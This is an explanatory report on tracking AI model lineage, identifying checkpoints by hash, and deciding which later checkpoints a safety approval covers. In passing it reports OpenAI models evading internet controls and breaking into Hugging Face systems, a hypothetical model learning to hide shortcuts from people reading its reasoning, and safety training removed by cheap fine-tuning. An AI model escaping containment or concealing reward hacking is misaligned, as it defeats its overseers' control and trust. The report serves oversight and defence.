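None of the five reliably captures the corrected filter. Any method that makes its record at launch will miss a change made mid-run without a restart, such as when someone replaces files in a data folder while the job is reading it. To capture that replacement, the data loader would have to log which files it read, with their hashes, at each stage of the run.

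The function that loads weights is probably the best place to record the edge to a parent checkpoint. Fine-tuning runs, restarts, merges and conversions all load weights, so a shared loading function could write a "used" edge with the checkpoint's hash every time. The function that saves checkpoints could compute that hash once and store it beside the files, so later jobs don't have to recompute it. An engineer who reads the files with other code would still leave no edge in the graph.

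There is little evidence on how many edges each method loses in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of oversight mechanisms, including lineage tracking. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

### A working system: SLAI T-Rex

The *SLAI T-Rex* team combined several of these methods in a system it described in July 2026. The team started from two open models by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, and specialized them for operations research. Its lineage chain has five stages:

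1. **Continued pretraining.** The run saves a snapshot of its configuration and a manifest.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The run saves the same two records. Software then compares the path from which it loaded its weights with the path to which the pretraining run saved.
3. **Conversion.** The converter rewrites the weights in the format used by Hugging Face. Its manifest names the source run, the checkpoint folder, the training iteration, the output folder and the pretraining lineage.
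4. **Deployment.** The launch script reads the converter's manifest from the weights folder. It then writes a manifest of its own, with the model's path, the name under which it runs and the address of the service.
5. **Evaluation.** If somebody gives the test software the location of the deployment manifest, it adds the full chain to the test results.

Each stage writes its manifest beside its output and puts a copy in a central registry of JSON text files. The local copy moves with the weights and remains available if the central registry is down. The central copies feed a dashboard that shows every run and the state of each link. The system needs no database, so it is realistic for a small team.

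The team also identifies a running model by the manifest in its weights folder rather than by its service name, because several versions can run under the same service name at different times. Each stage writes its manifest as soon as it finishes, before anyone can change or forget details such as the software version or the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). A run stopped early may already have saved usable checkpoints, which this rule doesn't clearly cover.

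Every link in the chain carries one of four confidence levels:

| Level | When it applies | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| exact_manifest | The later stage read a manifest that the earlier stage had written | Someone may have replaced the weights and left the manifest in place |
| path_match | Paths in two separate configuration records agree | The folder may have held different weights at different times |
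| inferred_from_log | Logs provide supporting evidence for the link | The team has reserved this level for future use |
| missing | There is not enough information to establish the link | The stage may never have had such a parent |

Labelling each link is an improvement on a graph in which every edge looks equally certain. However, the labels describe how the system found a link, and even the highest level does not confirm that the weights match the manifest. The manifest fields that the team lists do not include a content hash. If an engineer copied new weights into a folder that still held the old manifest, the launch script would read that manifest and report an exact match to the wrong training run. Adding a hash of the weights to the manifest and checking it at launch would catch the mismatch.

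The level "missing" is ambiguous, which matters to anyone looking for unreviewed models. To measure the benefit of continued pretraining, the team also fine-tuned the smaller DeepSeek model directly. On a test of whether the model sets up problems correctly, direct fine-tuning scored 48.73%, and fine-tuning after continued pretraining scored 59.39%. The directly fine-tuned model has no continued-pretraining parent, but the matching rule the team describes would mark its link "missing", just like that of a model whose parent nobody recorded. A fifth level, "none", would separate the two. The team also needs the links to make this comparison, because the 59.39% score is evidence about pretraining only if they know which checkpoint the run started from.

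Users can also add old runs to the graph by pointing the registration software at existing configuration files and checkpoint folders. A link added this way could carry the same path_match label as one recorded when the run happened, even though the folder may have changed since. PROV addresses this with what Moreau and Missier call a bundle, a set of lineage statements that has its own lineage. A bundle can record who added the link, when, and from what evidence.

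The last link, which connects an evaluation score to the weights that were tested, is optional. If nobody supplies the deployment manifest, the evaluation still runs, but the system can't automatically trace the score to particular weights. This is reasonable for everyday research, where blocking a test over a missing manifest would encourage people to avoid the system. It isn't good enough for an approval, because a reviewer could be reading the safety results of a different checkpoint. A developer can let any evaluation run but accept only linked results as evidence for approval.

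### Why a lost training record stays lost

A developer who finds a gap in the graph can rerun the job and check whether it produces the same model. This works if the model is simple enough. Vonderhaar and colleagues recorded the steps behind a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, then repeated them in Microsoft Excel and got the same line.

Repeating a large language model's training run won't produce the same model, as explained earlier, so the new hash will differ whether or not the claimed history is true. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a checkpoint's hash doesn't show whether the procedure in its record produced it. The hash can only show that a file is the same one somebody described.

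Developers often cannot repeat a training run. Outside data sources change without notice or a new version number, so last year's web crawl or supplier feed may no longer exist in the same form. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can save a snapshot of a dataset, but only if someone used them before training. Improvised cleaning steps may also be lost. yProv4ML was designed partly to let developers rerun an experiment from its record, but Padovani and colleagues describe this as a goal they have not yet reached. A pretraining run on trillions of tokens also costs too much to repeat.

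Conversion records are an exception because developers can often repair them afterwards if they have kept the source checkpoint. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, changing a file's format typically gives identical output from identical input. Suppose an engineer converted a checkpoint by hand, left no manifest, and says the result came from an approved model. A reviewer can repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings and compare the hashes. A match confirms the link, but a mismatch is less informative because the engineer may have used another version of the tool. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into recording training runs and model-written data as they happen.

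## Renamed checkpoints and how to identify a set of weights

A lineage record is useful only if a reader can tell which checkpoints it refers to. Suppose a manifest lists a model's parent as "base-final". By the time a reviewer reads it, someone may have renamed that checkpoint, moved it to another folder, or saved newer weights under the same name. The reviewer then has to work out whether a file called "base-final" is the model's actual parent.

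Developers commonly identify weights in five ways:

| Identifier | Example | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | "Coding Assistant 2" | Someone renames the model or uses the name for several checkpoints |
| File path | /models/chat/step-2000 | Someone moves the files or overwrites them |
| Movable alias | "latest" | Someone points the alias at another version |
| Hash of the whole file | One fingerprint per file | Any byte changes, even if every weight stays the same |
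| Hash of each tensor (a named array of weights) | One fingerprint per array | The numbers or their precision change, or the tensor's name does if the hash includes it |

People assign names, paths and aliases, so these can stay the same while the weights behind them change. SLAI T-Rex matches by path, so it has this weakness. Hashes, by contrast, can change even when the model is the same for all practical purposes.

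### Names on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence on model names comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and nobody enforces a naming scheme. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models there. They sampled 384 names, each from a different owner, and labelled the parts of each by meaning, such as base model, size or task. They found 148 combinations. The most common, at about 18% of the sample, was an invented name with no other information.

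Only 3,471 of the 52,227 names (6.64%) contained a version number. This is probably an undercount, because the search looked for a "v" followed by a digit and would have missed names like "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1". Ajibode and colleagues also used file hashes to detect 524,419 changes to weight files. Some of those changes may have only saved the same weights in another format, but many sets of weights must have been replaced without a change of name. The existing version numbers were not very informative either, because the kinds of changes in major versions (v1 to v2) did not differ significantly from those in minor ones (v1.1 to v1.2).

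Names can also be misleading. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and examined 14,296 model names. They point out that people write the names by hand, so a name can disagree with the configuration file, which gives the model's actual architecture. Meta, for example, named one model "nllb" because it had a new tokenizer, although its metadata lists a different architecture. The team built a tool that predicts a model's type from its structure with 94% accuracy. This could catch a checkpoint filed under the wrong model family, but it couldn't tell version 7 of a coding assistant from version 8, because both would have the same structure.

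Users may be able to tell that a model's files have changed but not how. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes AraBERT, an Arabic language model with its code on GitHub and its weights on Hugging Face. The developers made a fix on GitHub on 12 March 2020. A weight file on Hugging Face changed on 7 July, but nothing there indicates whether the new file includes the fix, and a hash would confirm only that the file changed.

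Some people rename models to hide what they are. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users then uploaded some of them to Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model", according to 404 Media. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models with each one's SHA-256 hash, a standard kind of content hash. A hub with such a list could recognize an exact copy under any name, but not an altered one.

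These figures come from a public hub with many casual users. An AI developer can enforce a naming scheme and probably does for its main models. Its researchers may still name experimental checkpoints as casually as Hugging Face users do, and those checkpoints are the most likely to be missing from the registry.

### Aliases that move

An alias is meant to be reassigned to newer versions of a model, so that an application can use the newest one without a code change. This causes problems when someone writes the alias into a permanent record. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that uses language models, includes calling a model only by an alias such as "gpt-4o" instead of a fixed version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". With only the alias, nobody can later tell which version a run used.

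*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public services of nine AI developers. All nine offered some form of versioned identifier, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 similarly named the models it tested as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without giving the dated versions. Abraham and Bucknall could see only what the companies published, so the companies' internal registries may well record which version each name referred to.

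Aliases are common inside training systems too. In reinforcement learning, some machines update the model while others run it to generate new attempts at a task. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that delivers the updated weights to the second group. Each training step produces a numbered version, and a machine can request a specific number, "latest", or a version a set number of steps behind the latest. This is convenient during training, but if an evaluation script logs only "latest", an hour later the result can't be matched to a checkpoint.

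The weights behind a product name can change within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, more than thirty sets of weights could serve users in a week under the same name. Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it, so each test result has to be labeled with the checkpoint as well as the product name.

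A simple remedy is to have a shared loading function record each checkpoint's hash and which version an alias pointed to. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other services they examined.

### Old names that lead to new models

A full name that includes the model's owner can be reused for a different model, though it seems safer than an alias. On Hugging Face, each model's name combines the owner's account name with a model name, and no two accounts can share a name at the same time. But in 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a different model under the same full name as an old one.

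The team demonstrated this on Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, which lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Vertex AI still listed several models whose owners had deleted their accounts. The team registered one of those account names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name. When they deployed the listed model, Vertex AI fetched the replacement, whose code gave them access to the environment running it. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names somebody could take over.

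If an owner deletes an account with its models, requests for those models fail, so users have some warning. Transfers are harder to notice because users never see an interruption. When an owner transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the owner then deletes the old account and somebody else registers its name, the redirect stops and the old name leads to the new account holder's model.

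Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers advise users to request a specific commit (one saved state of the repository) or to keep their own copy of the model. A request for an old commit should fail if somebody has recreated the repository, because the new repository would not contain that commit.

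The same mix-up can happen inside a company without an attacker. If one team deletes an abandoned project and another team reuses its name, an old script that loads "search/reranker" will get the new team's model instead of the one its author intended. A registry can prevent this by never letting anyone reuse a name, even after the original model is deleted.

### A worked example with hashes

Safetensors is a common file format for model weights. Each file begins with a header that lists every tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. The weights come after the header. For example, a tiny model in this format might have two tensors, "embed" and "output", each a 2 × 2 array of 32-bit numbers that takes up 16 bytes.

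There are two sensible ways to hash a tensor. Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, first hash the tensor's bytes. They then hash that result together with the tensor's name, number format and shape. A developer can also leave out the name. In the table below, short codes stand in for the real hashes, which are much longer:

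| What happens to the model | File hash | Tensor hashes with names | Tensor hashes without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1 | E1, O1 | e1, o1 |
| Someone renames the file | F1 | E1, O1 | e1, o1 |
| Someone splits it into two files, one tensor in each | F2, F3 | E1, O1 | e1, o1 |
| Someone renames both tensors | F4 | E2, O2 | e1, o1 |
| Someone lowers the precision to 16 bits | F5 | E3, O3 | e3, o3 |
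| Someone trains only "output" further | F6 | E1, O4 | e1, o4 |

**Splitting the file** gives two new files with different headers and less data, so neither matches F1. But each tensor keeps its bytes, name, format and shape, so its hash doesn't change. Ali and Cassioli also combine all the tensor hashes into one hash for the whole model. To reproduce that hash after a split, a tool would have to collect the tensors from both files first, because processing each file separately would give two new values.

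Different software libraries often use different names for the same parts of a model. Renaming the tensors doesn't change any weights, but it does change the file hash, because the names are in the file's header. It also changes any tensor hash that includes the name.

**Lowering the precision** changes every hash in the table. At 32 bits, a computer stores the number 0.1 as four bytes, written 3D CC CC CD. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI models, it becomes two bytes, 3D CD, which represent about 0.1001. Even 0.5, which both formats can represent exactly, goes from four bytes to two, so its hash changes although its value doesn't. Converting the rounded 0.1 back to 32 bits gives 3D CD 00 00, so the original value is lost. If a developer instead converts a bfloat16 model to 32 bits, anyone can convert it back and recover the original hashes.

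If a model has two tensors and only one is trained further, the other keeps the same hash. A reviewer who compares tensor hashes can therefore see that the original and retrained models share the "embed" tensor. Comparing file hashes doesn't reveal this. *TensorDex* (2026) explains that changing one byte gives the file a new hash, which hides everything the file still shares with earlier versions.

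The split in this example falls between tensors, but training software often cuts a single tensor into slices for different GPUs. The hash of a slice won't match the hash of the whole tensor, so a tool has to join the slices before hashing. Some converters also combine several tensors into one or swap an array's rows and columns, which changes the tensor hashes even if every number is unchanged.

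Leaving a tensor's name out of its hash makes it easier to find copies, but it can also produce false matches. For example, two unrelated models can share a hash because each contains a tensor of zeros with the same shape and format. Swapping two tensors of the same shape within a model would change its behavior, but it would not change an unordered list of hashes without names. A registry could therefore store hashes with names to confirm that a model is the approved one, and hashes without names to search for renamed copies.

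### What matching and differing hashes prove

Two files with the same SHA-256 hash can be treated as identical, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but they may still have the same origin. Four changes in the example above alter the file hash, even though the new files all came directly from the original model.

Fine-tuning is the most important case. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared three models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B with their parent and found that the differences between corresponding weights were small and centred on zero. Even a tiny change to a tensor gives it a different hash, so hashes can't show that it is closer to the original than a tensor from an unrelated model. A developer who searches for an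 approved checkpoint's hashes will find exact copies but can miss its descendants. Tests that compare the weights themselves are more useful for finding those.

A matching tensor hash does not show how two models are related, since either could descend from the other or both could descend from a third. Identical weights can also behave differently with different settings, as the Apertus team found when its converter dropped a setting. To identify the whole model, a developer should also hash the configuration and tokenizer files, and any adapter used with the weights.

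A hash check is reliable only if the recorded hash is correct. Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, points out that a hash can show that a file matches an expected value, but not who supplied that value. If an engineer replaces the weights and updates the manifest to match, the check will pass. Ali and Cassioli make a similar point about central registries, whose administrators can quietly rewrite old entries. Their solution is to publish the hashes on a public blockchain, which no single party can edit. Anyone can add an entry, though, so a user still has to know which entries came from the real owner. A company can protect its own records without a blockchain by having the training job write the hash to a log that allows new entries but no edits.

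Hashing every tensor is not hard, but there is little evidence that it works at full scale. Ali and Cassioli changed one byte at a time in small artificial models, and their software identified the altered tensor every time, which they note the design should guarantee. Hashing took under a second, but the largest test model had only 80 tensors of at most 50 KB each, or about 4 MB in total. A large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

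*Sentry* (2025) speeds up hashing by doing it on the GPU, using the weights already loaded there. It also checks the copy that is about to run, as a strict approval gate should. But if the serving software changes the precision or rearranges the tensors while loading them, the registry also needs a hash of the model in that form.

### Cursor, Kimi and a leftover name

In March 2026, a leftover name revealed a model's parent when hashes could not have done so. Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn worked this out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed it. One request contained the model's identifier:

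```
accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast
```

Anysphere makes Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. The rest looks like internal labelling, perhaps a date and a training step. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. VentureBeat's account is more convincing because it gives the identifier and explains how Fynn obtained it.

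Cursor confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, which is probably a mistake. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start and said Cursor would do so for its next model.

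In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says the company chose it after internal tests of coding knowledge and other abilities. Cursor also named Kimi K2.5 when it announced Composer 2.5, and said both versions started from the same checkpoint. Cursor's engineers had put the parent in the model's name, so nothing suggests they had lost track of it, but the company left gaps in what it told the public.

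Fynn's post suggested that Cursor "at least rename the model ID." If Cursor had called the model "composer-2-fast", the same request would have revealed nothing about Kimi. Cursor soon blocked the method Fynn had used to see the ID. Outsiders had no weights to hash, and Cursor's training would have changed most of the hashes anyway.

The name was a strong clue but not proof, because engineers can keep an old name after switching to a different base model. Only the statements from Cursor and Moonshot settled the matter. Inside a company, searching scripts and server settings for old model names is a quick way to find possible parents. It will work worst on the models closest to release, because someone is most likely to have given those a clean new name. A developer that wants to keep the parent on record should put the parent's hash in a separate registry field, where renaming the model cannot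 remove it.

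## Which later checkpoints an approval covers

Suppose reviewers approve a coding assistant for staff use on Monday. By Friday, engineers have converted the checkpoint to another format, trained it for another 500 steps and merged it with a colleague's experiment. The hashes show that the resulting files are all different, and the lineage graph shows that they came from the approved checkpoint, but neither shows whether Monday's tests still apply. Developers' safety policies and EU rules cover changed models, but they nearly always refer to "models" rather than checkpoints.

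### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay past work from Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI runs these tests before the model leaves its isolated environment because a model in staff use can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Release requires more tests, with outside testers for the most capable models, and a second review of the alerts from staff use.

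Reviewers assess the safeguards as well as the model, so an approval should list the safeguards it depends on, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. Serving the same weights without that classifier would be a different use from the one approved, even though the hash matches.

Running a checkpoint for research also counts as using it. In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, 日本時事新聞 reports, so a review before release would never have covered it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes risks that emerge before release, during development. The institute is offering best practice and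 does not intend to set requirements.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, had already applied some requirements to models still in development. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

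The newest proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still writing the framework. Permission to continue a run covers every checkpoint the run will save, but only for further training. It does not allow the developer to give any of those checkpoints to staff.

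### How OpenAI handles updated models

OpenAI has also published a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The framework refers to models and never to checkpoints. It applies mainly to models that customers can use, but also to some internal uses.

Under this framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. Those conditions are close to a list of the changes that would end an approval. If further training materially changes what a model can do, the company updates its report on the model. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version.

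For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under EU rules. The first exception still requires testing the new version to know that its capabilities haven't changed.

OpenAI has documented later versions in more than one way. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety document for an October update of two existing models, with its own tests of jailbreaks, hallucinations and obedience to restrictions. According to the list of publications on OpenAI's *Safety* page, the company documented GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October in an addendum to the safety document for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. An addendum suggests that some of Astra's results also apply to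 Terra, but its title doesn't indicate whether Terra was trained from Astra's weights, which a lineage record would need to include. The original *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on Astra's internal deployment, so the public record of one model can cover two of the three stages.

### Measuring change by compute

Earlier safety policies used compute to decide when a model had changed enough to need new tests. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* quotes the first version of that framework as promising evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy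 of October 2024 set the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their triggers in terms of models, and all three companies have since revised their policies.

METR, an independent evaluation group, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Google revised its policy in September 2025 to extend safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment for some dangerous capabilities, bringing it closer to OpenAI's staged system.

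Compute is a reasonable basis for scheduling capability tests during a long training run, but a poor one for deciding whether an approval still applies, because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 and with too little compute to trigger any compute threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a related problem: the company can now improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs." OpenAI responded with a growing set of automated evaluations that can keep up with these more frequent changes.

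### Modified models under EU law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its large pretraining run. Any changes the same provider then makes, before or after release, are part of that life cycle and do not create a new model. Monday's coding assistant and the version trained for 500 more steps therefore count as one model. This makes sense for assigning legal duties, because a provider can't escape them by renaming each checkpoint, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether old tests apply to new weights.

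The guidelines treat changes by another company differently. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than roughly a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute went into the Kimi base, so its own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore count as the provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. Under the same threshold, a company that spent a few dollars on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards would not count as the provider of a new model.

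The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way of meeting these duties. It reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Roughly, the developer must foresee no materially different risks, find no higher scores on relevant quick benchmarks, and know of no difference in the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk. The two models don't need to share weights, so a model trained from scratch could qualify. Even a fine-tuned copy of the reference model could fail to meet these conditions. A lineage record would still help with the last condition, because it lists what the developer changed.

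The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission can start imposing fines for breaches on 2 August 2026. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework partly to meet the Code.

Under the Code and OpenAI's framework, an assessment largely continues to apply until somebody has reason to doubt it, which puts the burden on whoever notices a change. A developer with a lineage graph can instead end each approval at the first change nobody has cleared.

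### A rule for coverage

Such a rule needs three terms. A **cleared change** is a type of job, such as conversion by a named tool, that reviewers have accepted in advance for a particular use. A **declared origin** is an artifact that someone has deliberately recorded as a starting point, such as random initial weights, a collected dataset or a model downloaded from another developer. Reviewers **quarantine** an artifact when they know or suspect it has a fault.

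Staff may then put a checkpoint to a use only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Reviewers have approved its hash for that use, or it descends from approved checkpoints only through cleared changes.
2. Every path back through its lineage ends at a declared origin.
3. Neither the checkpoint nor any of its ancestors is in quarantine.

As pseudocode:

```
allowed(c, use):
    c and all its ancestors are free of quarantine
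    and every path back from c ends at a declared origin
    and covered(c, use)

covered(c, use):
    reviewers approved hash(c) for this use
    or (c has at least one parent
        and the job that made c is a cleared change for this use
        and every parent of c is covered for this use)
```

The last line requires every parent to be covered because, if one approved parent were enough, an engineer could merge an approved model with any other model and keep the approval. The line requiring at least one parent is needed for models trained from scratch. They have no parents, so "every parent is covered" is automatically true of them. Without that line, such a model would pass whenever reviewers had cleared the type of job that made it, even if no one had approved any model.

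Conditions 2 and 3 apply to all ancestors, including datasets and the models that generated them. An approval extends to later checkpoints only through parents, because a model that merely learned from an approved model's answers has different weights.

A clearance should be narrow. "Format conversion" is too broad, since some conversions change how a model behaves. A better clearance would be "conversion to bfloat16 with version 4.1 of our converter, if the answers to a fixed set of prompts stay within an agreed tolerance." If reviewers clear small amounts of training, they should count steps from the last checkpoint they tested. Otherwise an engineer could run a hundred cleared jobs of 100 steps each, and the approval would still cover the result, 10,000 steps from the tested weights.

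The rule also depends on the accuracy of the edges it follows. An edge inferred from matching file paths may be good enough for a search, but approval should pass only along edges that include the parent's hash.

Condition 2 will block some models that reviewers have already approved, including older ones with poor records. For these, the reviewers could declare an origin such as "source unknown, accepted for staff use", with a name and a date. This replaces a blank field with a decision that somebody can question later. Olmo 3 would need a similar declaration for its Qwen ancestors.

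### Seven checkpoints

In this invented example, reviewers have approved one checkpoint for staff use, and the only change they have cleared is conversion to bfloat16 with converter 4.1. All the datasets have declared origins.

```
base-90k         trained from scratch on web-v2
chat-2000        fine-tuned from base-90k on talks-v3   (approved)
chat-2000-bf16   converted from chat-2000 by converter 4.1
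chat-2500        chat-2000 trained 500 steps further on talks-v3
side-800         found on a cluster disk; no registry entry, no job on record
mix-1            merged from chat-2000 and side-800
copy-1           trained from scratch to imitate chat-2000's answers
```

| Checkpoint | Staff use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| base-90k | No | Reviewers approved its child, and approval does not pass back to a parent |
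| chat-2000 | Yes | Reviewers approved this hash, and its whole lineage ends at declared origins |
| chat-2000-bf16 | Yes | It came from an approved parent through a cleared change |
| chat-2500 | No | Reviewers have not cleared further training |
| side-800 | No | It has no approval and no declared origin |
| mix-1 | No | Reviewers have not cleared merging, and one path ends at side-800 |
| copy-1 | No | It has none of the approved model's weights, and reviewers have not approved its own hash |

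It can make sense to block base-90k even though the chat model built from it has passed. The chat model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning, which base-90k never had.

A "no" means that the model needs a decision, not that it is unsafe. The decision on chat-2500 could be quick, because reviewers know its parent, the data and the number of steps. Converting it to bfloat16 first wouldn't remove the need for a decision. The converter is on the cleared list, but the converted model's parent would be chat-2500, which isn't covered.

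The merge is harder to fix. Even if reviewers tested mix-1 thoroughly and approved its hash, condition 2 would still block it until somebody traced side-800 or took responsibility for declaring it an origin. This requirement is strict, and some developers would prefer to rely on the tests. The argument for it is that reviewers use tests to check for particular faults, and an unknown parent may have introduced one that nobody thought to test for.

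If someone asked about public release instead, the answer would be "no" for all seven, because the approval covers only staff use.

### Tracing a fault to later models

Sometimes a developer discovers a fault after approving a model. Suppose a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, starting at step 1,200 of the run that produced chat-2000. The model could then learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them, and anyone who read its reasoning would think it had improved.

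After finding the mistake, the team would first quarantine every checkpoint the run saved after step 1,200. It would then follow the lineage graph forwards, from each artifact to the jobs that used it and then to what those jobs produced. The team would find the converted copy, chat-2500 and mix-1 through their weights, and copy-1 through the answers it was trained on. It would not find base-90k, which existed before the fault.

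Nobody could say whether side-800 was affected. Someone may have saved it at step 800 of the same run, before the penalty began, but that is a guess based on its name. A search that returned only known descendants would omit it and could understate the problem. The search should therefore list separately any checkpoints whose records are too incomplete to rule out the fault. For an AI developer with many abandoned experiments, that list could easily be the longest.

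The path through copy-1 matters even if a team reads and filters the training text before using it, because a filter can't remove a trait that no reader can see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that wasn't a number sequence. When they trained a copy of the original model on those sequences, the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to over 60%. Harmful tendencies passed between models in a similar way.

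The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. So after finding every model trained on a faulty model's text, the team can also use the lineage graph to check which of them share a weight ancestor with the faulty model, and examine those first. In the example, copy-1 began from new random weights, so this hidden route is probably weak. The risk would be higher if the team had started it from base-90k, which is also the parent of chat-2000. Either way, copy-1 could have picked up visible habits by ordinary imitation, since it was trained to imitate.

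Quarantine should also cover models that are already running. OpenAI's Control Room, which can halt research jobs centrally, shows that a developer can build a way to stop jobs quickly, but the developer still needs the lineage search to find which jobs to stop.

Under the rule as written, a quarantined ancestor blocks all its descendants indefinitely. That is right at first but later becomes too harsh, particularly if the fault arose early in pretraining and every current model descends from the faulty checkpoint. Reviewers need a way to release a particular descendant after testing it for the fault. They should tie the release to the descendant's hash and the fault they tested for, so that a later quarantine for another reason still blocks that descendant.

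### Testing one snapshot and deploying another

A developer can also get the lineage right but attach the wrong test results. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous chatbots. The score was high enough for second place, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the weights Meta released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had called the tested version experimental in its announcement, but many readers assumed that the score applied to the model they could download.

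OpenAI's o3 had a milder version of the same problem. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on its set of visual puzzles and reported a score of about 76% at the cheaper of two settings. In April 2025, it tested the released model, which OpenAI confirmed was different, and got 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. The settings don't correspond exactly, so the drop isn't all due to the change of model. Anyone who had approved or bought o3 based on the first result would have been relying on a score from weights that were not released.

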